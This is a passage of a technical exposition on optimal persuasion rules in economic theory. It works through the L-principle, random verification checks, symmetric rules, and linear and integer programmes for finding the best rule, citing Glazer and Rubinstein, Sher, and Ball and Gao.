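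To show that this rule is optimal, we fix how far each score is from 1/2, which leaves eight equally likely patterns of high and low scores. Each of the three patterns with two high scores forms an L with two of the three patterns that have one high score. The errors in each L add up to at least 1. Summing over the three L's, the errors in the patterns with two high scores plus twice the errors in those with one come to at least 3. A deterministic rule either errs on a pattern or doesn't, so it must err on at least two of the eight, which gives an error probability of at least 1/4. A rule with lotteries can't do better, because some deterministic rule would then also have an error probability below 1/4.

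### Two facts out of five

In the earlier example with five facts, the speaker needs at least three in her favour but can show only two. The 32 possible states are equally likely, and the listener has to decide which pairs should persuade him.

| Persuasive pairs | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Neighbours: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} | 1 | 4 | 5 |
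| Within the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the listener accepts any pair of favourable facts, he wrongly accepts in all ten states with exactly two favourable facts. If he requires the two facts to be neighbours, he wrongly accepts in only four of these states, but he also rejects a deserving speaker whose favourable facts are 1, 3 and 5. Requiring two facts from the same group avoids this wrong rejection, because any three facts must include two from one of the two groups. He then errs only in the four states where exactly two facts are favourable and both are in the same group.

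No static rule makes fewer than 4 mistakes. Each state with exactly three favourable facts forms an L with the three reject states where just two of those facts are favourable. There are ten such L's, and each reject state with two favourable facts belongs to three of them. Let E₃ be the sum of the errors in the states with three favourable facts, and E₂ the sum in those with two. Adding up the L's gives

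E₃ + 3E₂ ≥ 10.

A deterministic rule must make at least 4 mistakes, because with 3 or fewer the left side would be at most 9. The L-principle alone would allow a lower total, since an error of 1/3 in each of the ten states with two favourable facts satisfies the inequality and adds up to only 3⅓. But the 2006 theorem shows that some optimal static rule is deterministic, so a lottery over acceptance cannot bring the total below 4 either.

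In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) had already proved that a deterministic rule can make just 4 mistakes only by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two. It doesn't matter which facts go in which group. We can check this by counting. Accepting a single fact would cause 5 mistakes, so the rule must be a list of persuasive pairs. By the inequality, the list needs at least three pairs. With three pairs, the listener could make only one wrong rejection, so nine of the ten possible triples of facts would have to contain a persuasive pair. Each pair belongs to three triples, so no triple could contain two of the pairs. The pairs would therefore have no facts in common, which would require six facts, but there are only five.

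The list must therefore have four pairs, and every triple must contain at least one of them. Four pairs have eight places for the five facts, so some fact, say 5, appears at most once. If 5 did not appear at all, the list would have to contain all six pairs of the other facts, so 5 appears exactly once, say with 4. The triples {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 5} must each contain a persuasive pair, and 5 is paired only with 4, so {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} must be on the list. This gives the two groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}.

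### Equal evidence, unequal treatment

Under the best rule, the listener accepts only one of two pairs of facts, 1 and 2 or 1 and 4, even though nothing in the problem distinguishes the pairs. If he had picked either pair himself and found both facts favourable, the chance that the speaker deserved a yes would be 7/8.

Sher gives a precise definition of equal treatment. A symmetry relabels the states and the statements so that

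- the statements available in each relabelled state are the relabelled versions of those available in the original state;
- accept states become accept states, and reject states become reject states;
- every state keeps its probability.

A static rule is symmetric if, under every symmetry, the listener accepts each statement with the same probability as its relabelled version. In the five-fact example, any reordering of the facts is a symmetry, so a symmetric rule must give all ten pairs the same acceptance probability q. If the listener rejects anything less than a pair, the expected number of mistakes is 16(1 − q) + 10q, or 16 − 6q. This is lowest at q = 1, where he makes 10 mistakes. Equal treatment therefore leads to 6 extra mistakes, and a lottery over acceptance does not reduce that number.

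The main argument for the unequal rule is its greater accuracy. Among the speakers who can get a yes, 16 in 20 deserve it, compared with 16 in 26 if any pair will do. The listener can also learn more from the speaker's choice of facts than from the facts alone. If a speaker knows the groups and can offer only facts 1 and 4, she has no pair within a group, so she cannot have three favourable facts. Every deserving speaker who knows the rule can still get a yes, so the unequal treatment only determines which undeserving speakers succeed.

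The argument against it is stronger if the speaker does not know the groups. Suppose that she has exactly three favourable facts and picks two of them at random. In one of the ten possible cases, all three facts are in the same group and she is certain to get a yes. In the other nine, only one of her three pairs is persuasive, so her chance is 1/3. She deserves a yes in all ten cases, but on average she gets one only 40 percent of the time.

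The listener therefore needs groups that the speaker will recognize. The facts can be divided in ten equally accurate ways, and the problem gives no reason to prefer one. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest in the 2006 paper that the listener could choose a prominent division. If the facts concern Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, the listener can ask for two people of the same gender. In 2001 they gave a similar example with five cities, two of them in the Far East, and argued that real persuasion rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language.

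However, a familiar division may give people's opinions unequal weight. If the facts are the opinions of three women and two men, each woman's support counts in two persuasive pairs and each man's in only one. The listener could avoid this by placing the five people in a circle and accepting the support of any two neighbours. Each person's support would then count in two pairs, and any three people would include two neighbours. He would make 5 mistakes, one more than the minimum, and would still accept some pairs and reject others.

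The listener can also draw the groups at random and announce them before the speaker chooses her evidence. Every pair then has the same 40 percent chance of becoming persuasive, and the listener still makes 4 mistakes. If he keeps the draw secret, the speaker has a 40 percent chance of acceptance whichever pair she shows, and the expected number of mistakes rises to 13.6.

In some problems equal treatment does not increase the number of mistakes. Sher proves that there is a symmetric optimal static rule whenever the problem satisfies foresight, meaning that every accept state has a piece of evidence that is hardest to produce in reject states. The listener can then accept every statement that at least one optimal deterministic rule accepts. The five-fact example does not satisfy foresight because, when facts 1, 2 and 3 are favourable, each of the three pairs is available in a reject state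 where the other two are not. If the listener accepted every pair that is persuasive under some optimal division, he would accept all ten pairs and again make 10 mistakes.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies when a single speaker, who wants a yes in every state, chooses her own evidence and a listener answers yes or no. It holds for any evidence structure and any probabilities of the states. *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) extends the result to decisions with more than two outcomes under a concavity condition, which a yes-or-no decision always satisfies.

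The theorem shows that the listener gains nothing from a lottery held after he sees the evidence and before he answers. Glazer and Rubinstein note that such a lottery would not help in their 2004 model either. But the theorem does not apply to a lottery over which fact to check. The listener could announce the number u in advance because the speaker would show the same statement whatever it was, but if he announced which fact he was going to check, she could adjust her claim to suit it.

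In a 2004 example by Glazer and Rubinstein, there are three yes-or-no facts, and the listener should accept if at least two favour the speaker. The best deterministic rule makes 2 mistakes across the eight states, and a random check reduces the expected number to 1.5. In the five-fact example, the listener can ask the speaker to name three favourable facts and then demand proof of two of them, chosen at random. A speaker with only two favourable facts must lie about the third and passes with probability 1/3. The expected number of mistakes falls from 4 to 3⅓, and the listener no longer needs to divide the facts into groups.

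## Random choice of what to check

A judge wants to release a suspect only if two testimonies differ, and he has time to question only one of the witnesses. Suppose, as before, that each testimony can take one of four values and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The chance that the testimonies differ is 3/4. If the judge questions the first witness and hears the value 3, the chance is still 3/4, so the check alone doesn't help him decide. It does help if the lawyer must first report both testimonies without knowing which witness the judge will question.

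If both witnesses gave the value 3, the lawyer has to misreport at least one of them, because admitting that they agree would lose the case. She might report 3 for the first and 4 for the second. A judge who tosses a coin to choose the witness will find the false value half the time. But if the lawyer could predict which witness he would question, she would lie only about the other, and the suspect would always go free.

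The judge also learns something about the witness he does not question. Suppose a lawyer who has to lie picks at random among the six claims that change only one value. She reports 3 and 4, and the first witness confirms the 3. Either the claim is true, which had probability 1/16, or both witnesses said 3 and she picked this lie, which had probability 1/16 × 1/6. The chance that the testimonies differ has therefore risen from 3/4 to 6/7. In their 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein describe the lottery as a verification device that induces the speaker to pass on more information than the listener verifies.

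### Questions the speaker can predict

Sher proves that, for any kind of evidence, a dynamic rule without random requests can do no better than a static rule. As in the argument that led to the sets of persuasive facts, the listener can list every statement he would ever request and accept anyone who shows him one of them. Conversely, the listener can turn any deterministic static rule into a dynamic one by requesting the statement that the speaker would have shown. Since lotteries over acceptance do not help a static rule, the best static rule and the best dynamic rule without random requests have the same error probability.

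The second part of the theorem covers rules that use random requests but give every speaker a chance of a yes that is either 0 or 1. The listener can replace these rules with static ones too. For each accept state where the speaker is sure of a yes, he picks one statement that he might have requested from her and puts it on his list. If a speaker in some reject state also has this statement, she could have made the same claim and had some chance of a yes. Her chance must then have been 1, so the old rule already made a mistake in that state, and the list adds no new mistakes.

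A random check therefore reduces the error probability only if it gives some speakers a chance strictly between 0 and 1 of persuading the listener. In the testimony example, these speakers are the lawyers whose witnesses agree, and their chance is 1/2.

### Testimonies with more values

The judge's rule is an example of what Glazer and Rubinstein call the fair random mechanism. The speaker reports every aspect. If her report describes a reject state, the listener rejects. Otherwise, he checks one aspect, chosen with equal probability, and accepts if her report of that aspect is true.

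Now let each testimony have I possible values, with all I² combinations equally likely. If the witnesses differ, the lawyer tells the truth and always wins. If they agree, she wins half the time. They agree in I of the combinations, so the expected number of mistakes is I/2.

| Values per testimony | States | Release everyone | Best deterministic rule | Fair random check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
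| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

One of the best deterministic rules is to release the suspect if the lawyer can show a value other than 1. The judge then errs in every matching state except (1, 1), so he makes I − 1 mistakes, only one fewer than if he released everyone. The earlier argument for four values works for any I, so no deterministic rule leads to fewer mistakes.

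No rule of any kind makes fewer than I/2 mistakes. For each pair of values i and j, with i below j, the states (i, j), (i, i) and (j, j) form an L. There are I(I − 1)/2 of these L's, and each matching state belongs to I − 1 of them. Let D be the sum of the errors in the matching states and E the sum in the other states that appear in the L's. Adding up the L's gives

(I − 1)D + E ≥ I(I − 1)/2.

Dividing by I − 1 gives D + E/(I − 1) ≥ I/2. The total D + E is at least as large as the left side, so it is also at least I/2.

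### Two favourable facts out of three

In the earlier example with three yes-or-no facts, each is equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and the listener wants to accept if at least two do. He asks the speaker to name two favourable facts, checks one at random, and accepts if it is favourable. A speaker with two or three favourable facts always succeeds. A speaker with only one has to name a false one as well, so she succeeds half the time. A speaker with none always fails. Mistakes therefore occur only in the three states with exactly one favourable fact, and the expected number is 3 × ½ = 1.5 across the eight states, an error probability of 3/16.

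The listener benefits from the speaker's silence about the third fact. Under the fair random mechanism, the speaker would instead report all three facts, and the listener would check each with probability 1/3. A speaker whose only favourable fact is the first could report that facts 1 and 2 are favourable and fact 3 is not. Two of these three claims are true, so she would succeed with probability 2/3. A speaker with no favourable facts could make the same report and succeed with probability 1/3. The expected number of mistakes would be 3 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 2⅓, which is worse than under the best deterministic rule.

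The listener must also ask for the right number of favourable facts. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller who tells a buyer which k of a product's attributes are the best. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys if it is good. As k increases, the attribute he checks is less likely to be good, so he buys less often. The next table applies this procedure to the three facts.

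| Facts named | Chance with one favourable fact | Chance with two | Chance with three | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |

If the speaker names only one fact, anyone with a single favourable fact succeeds. If she names all three, she tells the listener nothing, so he checks one at random. He then makes fewer wrong acceptances than when she names two, but he also makes some wrong rejections.

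Ball and Gao prove that, in their setting, a speaker's chance of acceptance can grow at most in proportion to her number of favourable facts. Suppose the listener accepts only if the fact he checks is favourable. A speaker with m − 1 favourable facts can copy the claim of a speaker who has those facts and one more, and she does worse only if the listener checks the one she lacks. Averaged over which of the m facts is missing, her chance of acceptance is at least (m − 1)/m of the other speaker's. A single check therefore separates speakers less well when the listener requires many favourable facts. If he accepts everyone who has nine, he must accept speakers with eight at least 8/9 of the time on average.

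Every rule makes at least 1.5 errors in the three-fact example. The eight states form the same L's as the eight patterns of high and low scores in the 2006 example with three scores, so the errors in the states with two favourable facts plus twice the errors in the states with one again come to at least 3. The total number of errors is at least half that sum. A deterministic rule makes a whole number of errors, so it makes at least 2, an error probability of 1/4. The listener can achieve this by ignoring the third fact and accepting anyone who shows that either of the others is favourable.

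In the example with three scores, where the listener wants to accept if the median is above 1/2, the error probability is at least 1/4 if the speaker chooses which score to show. The listener can do better by asking her to name two scores above 1/2 and then checking one of them at random. This reduces the error probability to 3/16, which is the lower bound given by Sher's proof that the L-principle also holds for dynamic rules.

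### Why half-mistakes can be cheaper

With three possible testimonies, the reject states that matter are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). In the example with three facts, they are the three states with one favourable fact. In both examples, any two of these reject states form an L with some accept state. If the listener makes no mistakes in the accept states, the probabilities of a mistake in any two of the three reject states must therefore add up to at least 1. Under a deterministic rule, each probability is 0 or 1, so at least two of them must be 1, for a total of at least 2. With a random check, each probability is 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

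The earlier job example has only two such reject states, so a rule that always errs in the less likely one makes fewer mistakes on average than a rule that errs half the time in each.

Random checks also let the listener treat equivalent facts equally. Sher shows that there is always a symmetric optimal dynamic rule, because the listener can average an optimal rule over all the ways of relabelling equivalent evidence without increasing the error. With three facts, he no longer has to choose one to ignore.

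### An even number of ones

One of Sher's examples has three bits, each 0 or 1, and eight equally likely states. The listener wants to accept if the number of ones is even (zero or two). Knowing only two of the bits would not help him decide whether to accept.

The best static rule is to accept anyone who can show a 0. This correctly rejects a speaker with three ones but wrongly accepts in the three states with exactly one 1, so the error probability is 3/8. Suppose the listener instead asks for all three bits and checks one at random. An undeserving speaker can change one bit in her report to make the number of ones even. She succeeds unless he checks that bit, so her chance is 2/3. With four reject states, the expected number of mistakes is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, which gives an error probability of 1/3.

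To see why no rule can do better, take an accept state where the speaker gets a yes with probability a. Changing any one of the three bits leads to a reject state, which we can call a neighbour. Whichever bit the listener requests, the speakers in two of the three neighbours could make the same claim and meet the request. The errors in the three neighbours therefore add up to at least 2a. Each reject state is a neighbour of three accept states, so adding these inequalities over the four accept states gives

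3 × (errors in reject states) ≥ 2 × (4 − errors in accept states).

The errors in the reject states are therefore at least 8/3 minus two-thirds of the errors in the accept states, so the total is at least 8/3. A deterministic rule makes a whole number of errors, so it makes at least 3.

This example also shows that the L-principle can miss a limit on dynamic rules. An error of 1/2 in every reject state would satisfy all the L's and give an error probability of 1/4. But if the listener always accepts in the accept states, the errors in the three neighbours of each accept state must add up to at least 2, and three errors of 1/2 add up to only 3/2.

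With n bits and k checks, the lowest error probability is (n − k)/2n. For ten bits and one check, this is 45 percent, hardly better than the 50 percent error from always saying no. Each further check lowers it by five percentage points.

### The one-third bound

In a problem with two aspects, the best rule has an error probability of at most 1/3, whatever the probabilities of the states. Glazer and Rubinstein derive this bound by comparing two simple rules.

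- If the listener always says no, he errs exactly when he should have accepted, with probability δ.
- If he uses the fair random mechanism, a deserving speaker can tell the truth and always succeed. An undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one aspect, so the listener catches her at least half the time. The error probability is at most (1 − δ)/2.

If δ is at most 1/3, the listener can always say no. If δ is higher, (1 − δ)/2 is below 1/3, so he can use the random check. So one of the two rules always keeps the error probability at or below 1/3.

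No lower bound holds for every problem. When the judge wants two three-valued testimonies to agree, the lowest error probability is exactly 1/3, as we saw by dividing the nine states into three L's.

The guarantee depends on choosing at random which testimony to check. Suppose the judge wants to release the suspect only if two testimonies, each with four possible values, differ, but agreement is more common than before. Each of the four matching states has probability 0.15, and each of the other twelve has probability 1/30. The fair random check errs with probability 0.3. The best deterministic rule releases the suspect if either testimony has one particular value, say 1. This rule wrongly releases him in (1, 1) and wrongly holds him in the six states where the testimonies differ but neither is 1. Its error probability is 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, which is above the bound.

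The same comparison gives a weaker guarantee when there are more aspects and still only one check. A speaker who lies about one of n aspects succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n under the fair random mechanism. Setting δ equal to (1 − δ)(n − 1)/n gives a bound of (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 2/5 for three aspects and approaches 1/2 as n grows. Ball and Gao note that a listener can sometimes learn the whole state from one check if the speaker's reward depends in a suitable way on the listener's beliefs, but not if the speaker only wants the listener to say yes.

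### When random checks do not help

If the judge wants the testimonies to agree rather than differ, randomizing gains him nothing when there are I ≥ 3 possible values. As in the three-valued case, he can do no better than always say no, which leads to I mistakes, because the I² states contain I L's that do not overlap. For each i below I, one L consists of (i, i), (i + 1, i) and (i, i + 1). The remaining L consists of (I, I), (1, I) and (I, 1).

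The fair random check does much worse as I grows. A lawyer whose witnesses said 3 and 7 can claim that both said 3, and she succeeds half the time. The same is true in every state where the testimonies differ, so the expected number of mistakes is I(I − 1)/2. With ten values, this is 45, compared with 10 if the judge always says no. The judge still catches half of the lies, but the lawyer now needs to lie in 90 states and can tell the truth in only 10.

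The earlier example with two scores and a pass mark of 2/3 also needed no lottery. Glazer and Rubinstein extend this result to other problems on the unit square that satisfy three conditions:

- The two scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
- The accept set A is monotonic: raising either score never turns an accept state into a reject state.
- The reject set R is closed, convex and nonempty. Convexity means that the straight line between any two reject states contains only reject states.

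There is then an optimal rule with fixed pass marks z₁ and z₂ for the two scores. For example, suppose the listener wants to accept when x₁² + x₂² ≥ 1, so the reject set is a quarter disc. The best pass mark is 2/√5, or about 0.89, for both scores, and the error probability is about 0.14, compared with about 0.39 for the fair random check.

The proof generalizes the one for the 2/3 mark. Suppose both best pass marks are below 1. Among speakers whose first score is exactly z₁ and whose second score is below z₂, half must deserve a yes, because otherwise the listener could do better by moving the mark. The boundary of R therefore passes through (z₁, z₂/2) and, by the same argument, through (z₁/2, z₂). In the disc example, z² + (z/2)² = 1, so z = 2/√5.

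We can now place each of the rule's mistakes in its own L.

| Mistake at (x₁, x₂) | Other states in the L |
|---|---|
| Wrong rejection, both scores below their marks | reject states (x₁ − z₁/2, x₂) and (x₁, x₂ − z₂/2) |
| Wrong acceptance, first score above z₁ | accept state (x₁, x₂ + z₂/2) and reject state (x₁ − z₁, x₂ + z₂/2) |
| Wrong acceptance, second score above z₂ | accept state (x₁ + z₁/2, x₂) and reject state (x₁ + z₁/2, x₂ − z₂) |

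Convexity keeps these L's from overlapping. The reject states (x₁ − z₁/2, x₂) in the first row and (x₁ − z₁, x₂ + z₂/2) in the second lie in the same part of the square. They could coincide only if the boundary of R became flatter as x₁ increased. But if R is convex and A is monotonic, the boundary can only keep the same slope or become steeper. Every rule therefore produces at least as much error as the two pass marks.

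If R is not convex, a random check may help even when A is monotonic. In a 2004 example, each of two aspects has a value from 1 to 5, and all 25 states are equally likely. The listener wants to reject if either value is 1 or if both are 2. R is not convex here because (1, 5) and (5, 1) are reject states, but (3, 3), halfway between them, is an accept state.

| Second value | First value 1 | First value 2 | First value 3 | First value 4 | First value 5 |
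|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | R4 | A4 | A | A | A4 |
| 4 | R1 | A | A | A1 | A |
| 3 | R2 | A2 | A | A | A |
| 2 | R3 | R4 | A3 | A | A4 |
| 1 | R | R2 | R3 | R1 | R4 |

The states numbered 1, 2 and 3 form three L's that do not overlap, so they account for at least 3 mistakes. The six states numbered 4 include three reject states, and each pair of reject states forms an L with one of the three accept states. As in the testimony example, these six states account for at least 1.5 mistakes, so the total is at least 4.5.

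The fair random check makes 4.5 mistakes. The speaker in (1, 1) always fails, because no accept state shares a value with hers, and each of the other nine undeserving speakers succeeds half the time. A deterministic rule must make at least 5 mistakes, and the listener can achieve this minimum by ignoring the second aspect and accepting if the first is at least 2.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. If we make (2, 2) an accept state, the reject set is still not convex, but the listener no longer benefits from a lottery. He can still accept when the first value is at least 2, which now causes 4 mistakes. No rule does better, because the states (j, j), (1, j) and (j, 1) form four non-overlapping L's, one for each j from 2 to 5. The conditions on A and R also apply only to uniform probabilities. Sher shows that foresight is another sufficient condition, for general evidence and any probabilities.

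### What can go wrong in practice

A random check loses some of its value if the speaker can partly predict it. Suppose the lawyer knows that the judge questions the first witness with probability q, which is above 1/2. If the witnesses agree, she tells the truth about the first and lies about the second, and she succeeds with probability q. With four possible values, the expected number of mistakes is 4q, which is below the deterministic minimum of 3 only if q is below 3/4. When the speaker names two facts out of three, the listener may tend to check whichever she names first. She will then name her true fact first, and the random check is better than the best deterministic rule only if he checks that fact less than two-thirds of the time.

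The speaker must also commit to a claim before the draw. If she learns the result first, or can change her claim after learning it, she can always lie about a part the listener won't check. Allowing a second attempt also weakens the check. If a lawyer whose witnesses agree can get a new coin toss after a failure, her chance of success rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With four values, the judge then expects 3 mistakes, so he does no better than with the deterministic rule.

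A claim can be too vague for a single check to refute. If the lawyer says only that the testimonies differ, any answer from one witness is consistent with her claim. She will therefore succeed in every state, and the judge will make as many mistakes as if he released everyone. But she can make a refutable claim without giving exact values, such as that the first testimony is 1 or 2 and the second is 3 or 4. If the testimonies agree, at least one part of this claim is false, and the judge has at least an even chance of checking a false part.

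In general, the listener should require a separate claim about each aspect he might check, and together these claims should rule out every reject state. Otherwise, a speaker in a reject state that remains possible can make every claim truthfully and is certain to succeed. Requiring more detail than this may not help, and in the three-fact example it made the random check worse. It also gives a deserving speaker more chances to misremember something and fail the check.

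Finally, the listener may be unable to randomize credibly. He does not need to deter the speaker from lying, since she loses nothing by lying in a reject state. A real coin toss catches her half the time even if she wrongly believes that he always questions the first witness. But if he chooses by instinct, he may fall into habits, such as calling whichever witness is easier to reach, and a lawyer who often appears before him could learn them.

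Other people may also need to trust the lottery. Suppose an employer claims to have tossed a coin and then calls the one firm that will praise his friend. Someone who reviews the decision later sees a single call, just as if the toss had been fair. The employer can avoid suspicion by taking the worker's claims in writing and then drawing the firm's name in front of a witness. If he can't arrange this, he can use the best deterministic rule instead. That adds half a mistake in the five-by-five example, and four mistakes out of a hundred states when he wants two ten-valued testimonies to differ.

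## Computing the best rule

In the earlier examples, we guessed a good rule and then looked for enough L's to prove that no other rule does better. An employer with twenty grades of reference from each of two firms, all with different probabilities, needs a procedure that doesn't rely on guessing. If there are two aspects and he can choose at random which to check, he can find the best rule by solving a linear programme, which means minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve such problems with many thousands of unknowns.

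### Two aspects and a random check

Glazer and Rubinstein treat the error μ(x) in each state as an unknown and solve the following problem:

minimize Σ p(x) μ(x), summed over all states,

subject to μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1 for every L, and μ(x) ≥ 0 for every state.

By the L-principle, every rule satisfies these constraints, so no rule can have an error probability below the minimum they allow. But some sets of numbers satisfy the constraints without coming from any rule. For example, if (i, j), (i, s) and (t, j) are all accept states, the constraints may allow an error of 0 in the first and 1 in the other two. No rule can produce these errors, because if the speaker in (i, j) always succeeds, the speaker in at least one of the other two states could copy her claim and sometimes succeed.

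Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this problem never arises at the minimum, by turning any solution into a rule. If the speaker claims to be in a reject state, the listener says no. If she claims an accept state (i, j), he reads three probabilities off the solution:

- he rejects outright with probability μ(i, j);
- he checks the first aspect with a probability equal to the smallest error among the reject states whose first value is i;
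- he checks the second aspect with a probability equal to the smallest error among the reject states whose second value is j.

If there are no reject states with that value, he uses 1 instead. After a check, he accepts if it confirms the claim. When μ(i, j) is positive, the three probabilities add up to 1, because otherwise a smaller μ(i, j) would also satisfy the constraints. When μ(i, j) is zero, the last two may add up to more than 1, and he can reduce them until their sum is 1.

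An undeserving speaker in state (i, s) can pass a check only if her claim includes one of her true values. If she claims i, the listener checks the first aspect with probability at most μ(i, s), because he chose the smallest error from a list that includes μ(i, s). The same holds if she claims s. A deserving speaker in state (i, j) who tells the truth fails with probability μ(i, j). The rule's errors are therefore no higher than the solution's, and since the solution is a minimum, they are equal.

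The job example has a single L, so the employer minimizes

0.4 μ(good, good) + 0.1 μ(good, bad) + 0.2 μ(bad, good) + 0.3 μ(bad, bad),

where the first three errors must add up to at least 1. The cheapest solution sets μ(good, bad) to 1 and the rest to 0. After a claim of two good records, the employer therefore calls the first firm with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. When the judge wants two four-valued testimonies to differ, an optimal solution has an error of 1/2 in each matching state. After the claim (3, 4), he questions the first witness with probability μ(3, 3) and the second with probability μ(4, 4), which gives the fair random check.

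### Why a fair coin is enough

The listener never needs to check an aspect with a probability such as 0.37. Glazer and Rubinstein conjectured that the errors in the linear programme could always be 0 or 1 in accept states and 0, 1/2 or 1 in reject states. The mathematician Noga Alon, whom they asked, showed that they were only partly right. He proved that every extreme solution takes only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, in accept states as well as reject states. They cite this theorem from a manuscript of Alon (2008), in *Problems and results in extremal combinatorics*. An extreme solution is a corner of the region that the constraints allow, and at least one corner is always optimal. If several corners are optimal, so are their averages, which may contain other fractions, so the listener should use a method that returns a corner, such as the simplex method.

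After any claim to be in an accept state, the listener therefore needs only one of four responses:

- reject;
- check one particular aspect;
- toss a fair coin to decide which aspect to check;
- toss a fair coin to decide between rejecting and checking one particular aspect.

The listener sometimes has to randomize. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with 56 equally likely states, in which one aspect has eight values and the other has seven. The best rule makes 16 mistakes on average, and every rule that achieves this accepts at least one deserving speaker with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

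We can see why halves are enough by giving each value of each aspect a grade between 0 and 1. The grade is the highest probability with which the listener will check that aspect after a claim that includes the value. Let aᵢ be the grade of value i of the first aspect, and bⱼ the grade of value j of the second. A deserving speaker can succeed with probability aᵢ + bⱼ, or 1 if the sum is larger. An undeserving speaker can keep only one true value in her claim, so her chance is at most the larger of aᵢ and bⱼ. Choosing the best rule amounts to choosing grades that minimize

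Σ p(i, j) max(0, 1 − aᵢ − bⱼ) over accept states + Σ p(i, j) max(aᵢ, bⱼ) over reject states.

If every grade is 0 or 1, the values with grade 1 are the persuasive facts of a deterministic rule.

Now draw a number u at random between 0 and 1/2. Round grades below u down to 0, round grades above 1 − u up to 1, and set the rest to 1/2. A grade of 0.3 becomes 1/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.3. Every other grade also keeps its original value on average. Because the rounding preserves the order of the grades, and the rounded values of g and 1 − g always add up to 1, each term in the formula keeps its average too. The average total is therefore unchanged, so for at least one value of u, the rounded grades give a total no higher than the original. These grades are all 0, 1/2 or 1.

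### Static rules

If the speaker chooses which evidence to show, the listener has an optimal rule without lotteries, so he can require every error to be 0 or 1. Using the general form of an L, in which T is a set of reject states, the problem becomes:

minimize Σ p(x) μ(x), summed over all states,

subject to μ(x) + Σ μ(y) ≥ 1 for every L, where the sum is over all y in T, and μ(z) = 0 or 1 for every state.

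This integer programme gives the best static rule for any kind of evidence. To recover the rule from the solution, the listener accepts a statement if every reject state where it is available has an error of 1. A speaker in a reject state with an error of 0 then has no persuasive statement. A speaker in an accept state with an error of 0 must have at least one. Otherwise, each of her statements would be available in some reject state with an error of 0. Her state and those reject states would then form an L whose errors add up to 0, which violates the programme's constraints.

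The list of L's can be very long. If an accept state has ten statements and each is available in ten different reject states, that accept state alone may belong to ten billion L's.

### A programme for any kind of evidence

Sher avoids listing the L's by including the listener's requests as unknowns. For each accept state x and each statement m available there, β(x, m) is the probability that he requests m after the claim x. The unknowns also include the error μ(z) in every state. Sher's programme, which he calls P0, is:

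minimize Σ p(z) μ(z), summed over all states, subject to

1. 1 − μ(x) = Σ β(x, m), summed over all m in σ(x), for every accept state x;
2. μ(y) ≥ Σ β(x, m), summed over all m in both σ(x) and σ(y), for every accept state x and reject state y;
3. μ(z) ≥ 0 and β(x, m) ≥ 0 throughout.

The first constraint concerns a deserving speaker who tells the truth. She can meet any request, so she fails only if the listener turns her down without making one. The second concerns an undeserving speaker in state y who claims to be in state x. She succeeds if the listener requests something she has, so the error in her state must be at least the probability of such a request. There is one such constraint for every claim she might make, so the error is at least the probability that her best lie succeeds. The third constraint rules out negative probabilities and, together with the first, keeps the total probability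 of a request at or below 1. The programme needs no request probabilities for claims to be in a reject state, because the listener always turns these down.

At the minimum, a deserving speaker never gains by claiming a different accept state, even though no constraint rules this out. Suppose a speaker in accept state x would do better by claiming another accept state, x′. The listener could then respond to the claim x with only those requests from his response to x′ that she can meet. She would succeed more often, and an undeserving speaker would gain nothing, since she could already have claimed x′. The original solution was therefore not a minimum.

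The same programme gives the best static rule if we require every β(x, m) to be 0 or 1. The minimum is the same if we instead require every μ(z) to be 0 or 1.

### Where the L's fall short

For dynamic rules with three or more aspects, listing all the L's and solving the programme as in the two-aspect case gives only a lower bound, which the listener may be unable to reach.

As we saw, when the number of ones among three bits must be even, the L's allow an error probability of 1/4, with an error of 1/2 in every reject state. Suppose the listener wants a rule with these reject-state errors. A speaker who lies about one bit passes a check of either of the other two, so the probabilities of any two checks can add up to at most 1/2. All three probabilities then add up to at most 3/4, so the listener must reject honest, deserving speakers at least a quarter of the time. If he checks each bit with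 probability 1/4, the overall error probability is 3/8, no better than the best static rule. Under P0, he checks each bit with probability 1/3, which lowers the overall error probability to 1/3.

Suppose there are n aspects and the listener can check k of them. Sher proves that the L's give the right minimum for every problem only if n − k = 1, which means each check omits one aspect. A speaker who lies about one aspect then passes only the check that omits it, and a speaker who lies about more never passes. If each check omits more than one aspect, a liar can pass several checks. P0 adds up the probabilities of these checks, but the L's do not.

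The gap can be large. With ten bits and one check, the lowest possible error probability in the same problem is 45 percent, but the L's give a lower bound of 25 percent. In other problems the L's are exact even though n − k is greater than 1. For example, with five facts and two checks, the random check reaches their lower bound of 3⅓ mistakes. With three or more aspects, he should therefore use P0 unless n − k = 1 or he can find a rule that reaches the bound. This applies only to dynamic rules, because the integer programme with L's is exact for static rules.

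### Foresight and the minimum cut

Foresight requires each accept state to have a piece of evidence such that any reject state with that piece also has all of the accept state's other evidence. Sher calls a request for this piece the obvious question. For example, suppose documents can be ranked by how hard they are to forge, and anyone who can forge one can forge all the easier ones. The listener should then ask the speaker for the hardest-to-forge document she claims to have.

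The obvious question may still not be worth asking, because some undeserving speakers can answer it. Sher's example with eight states shows how to decide whether to ask it. The last column lists the reject states where the speaker could answer it.

| State | Right answer | Probability | Statements available | Obvious question | Who else could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | 3/16 | m1, m2, m3 | m1 | 7, 8 |
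| 2 | accept | 2/16 | m2, m3 | m2 | 6, 7, 8 |
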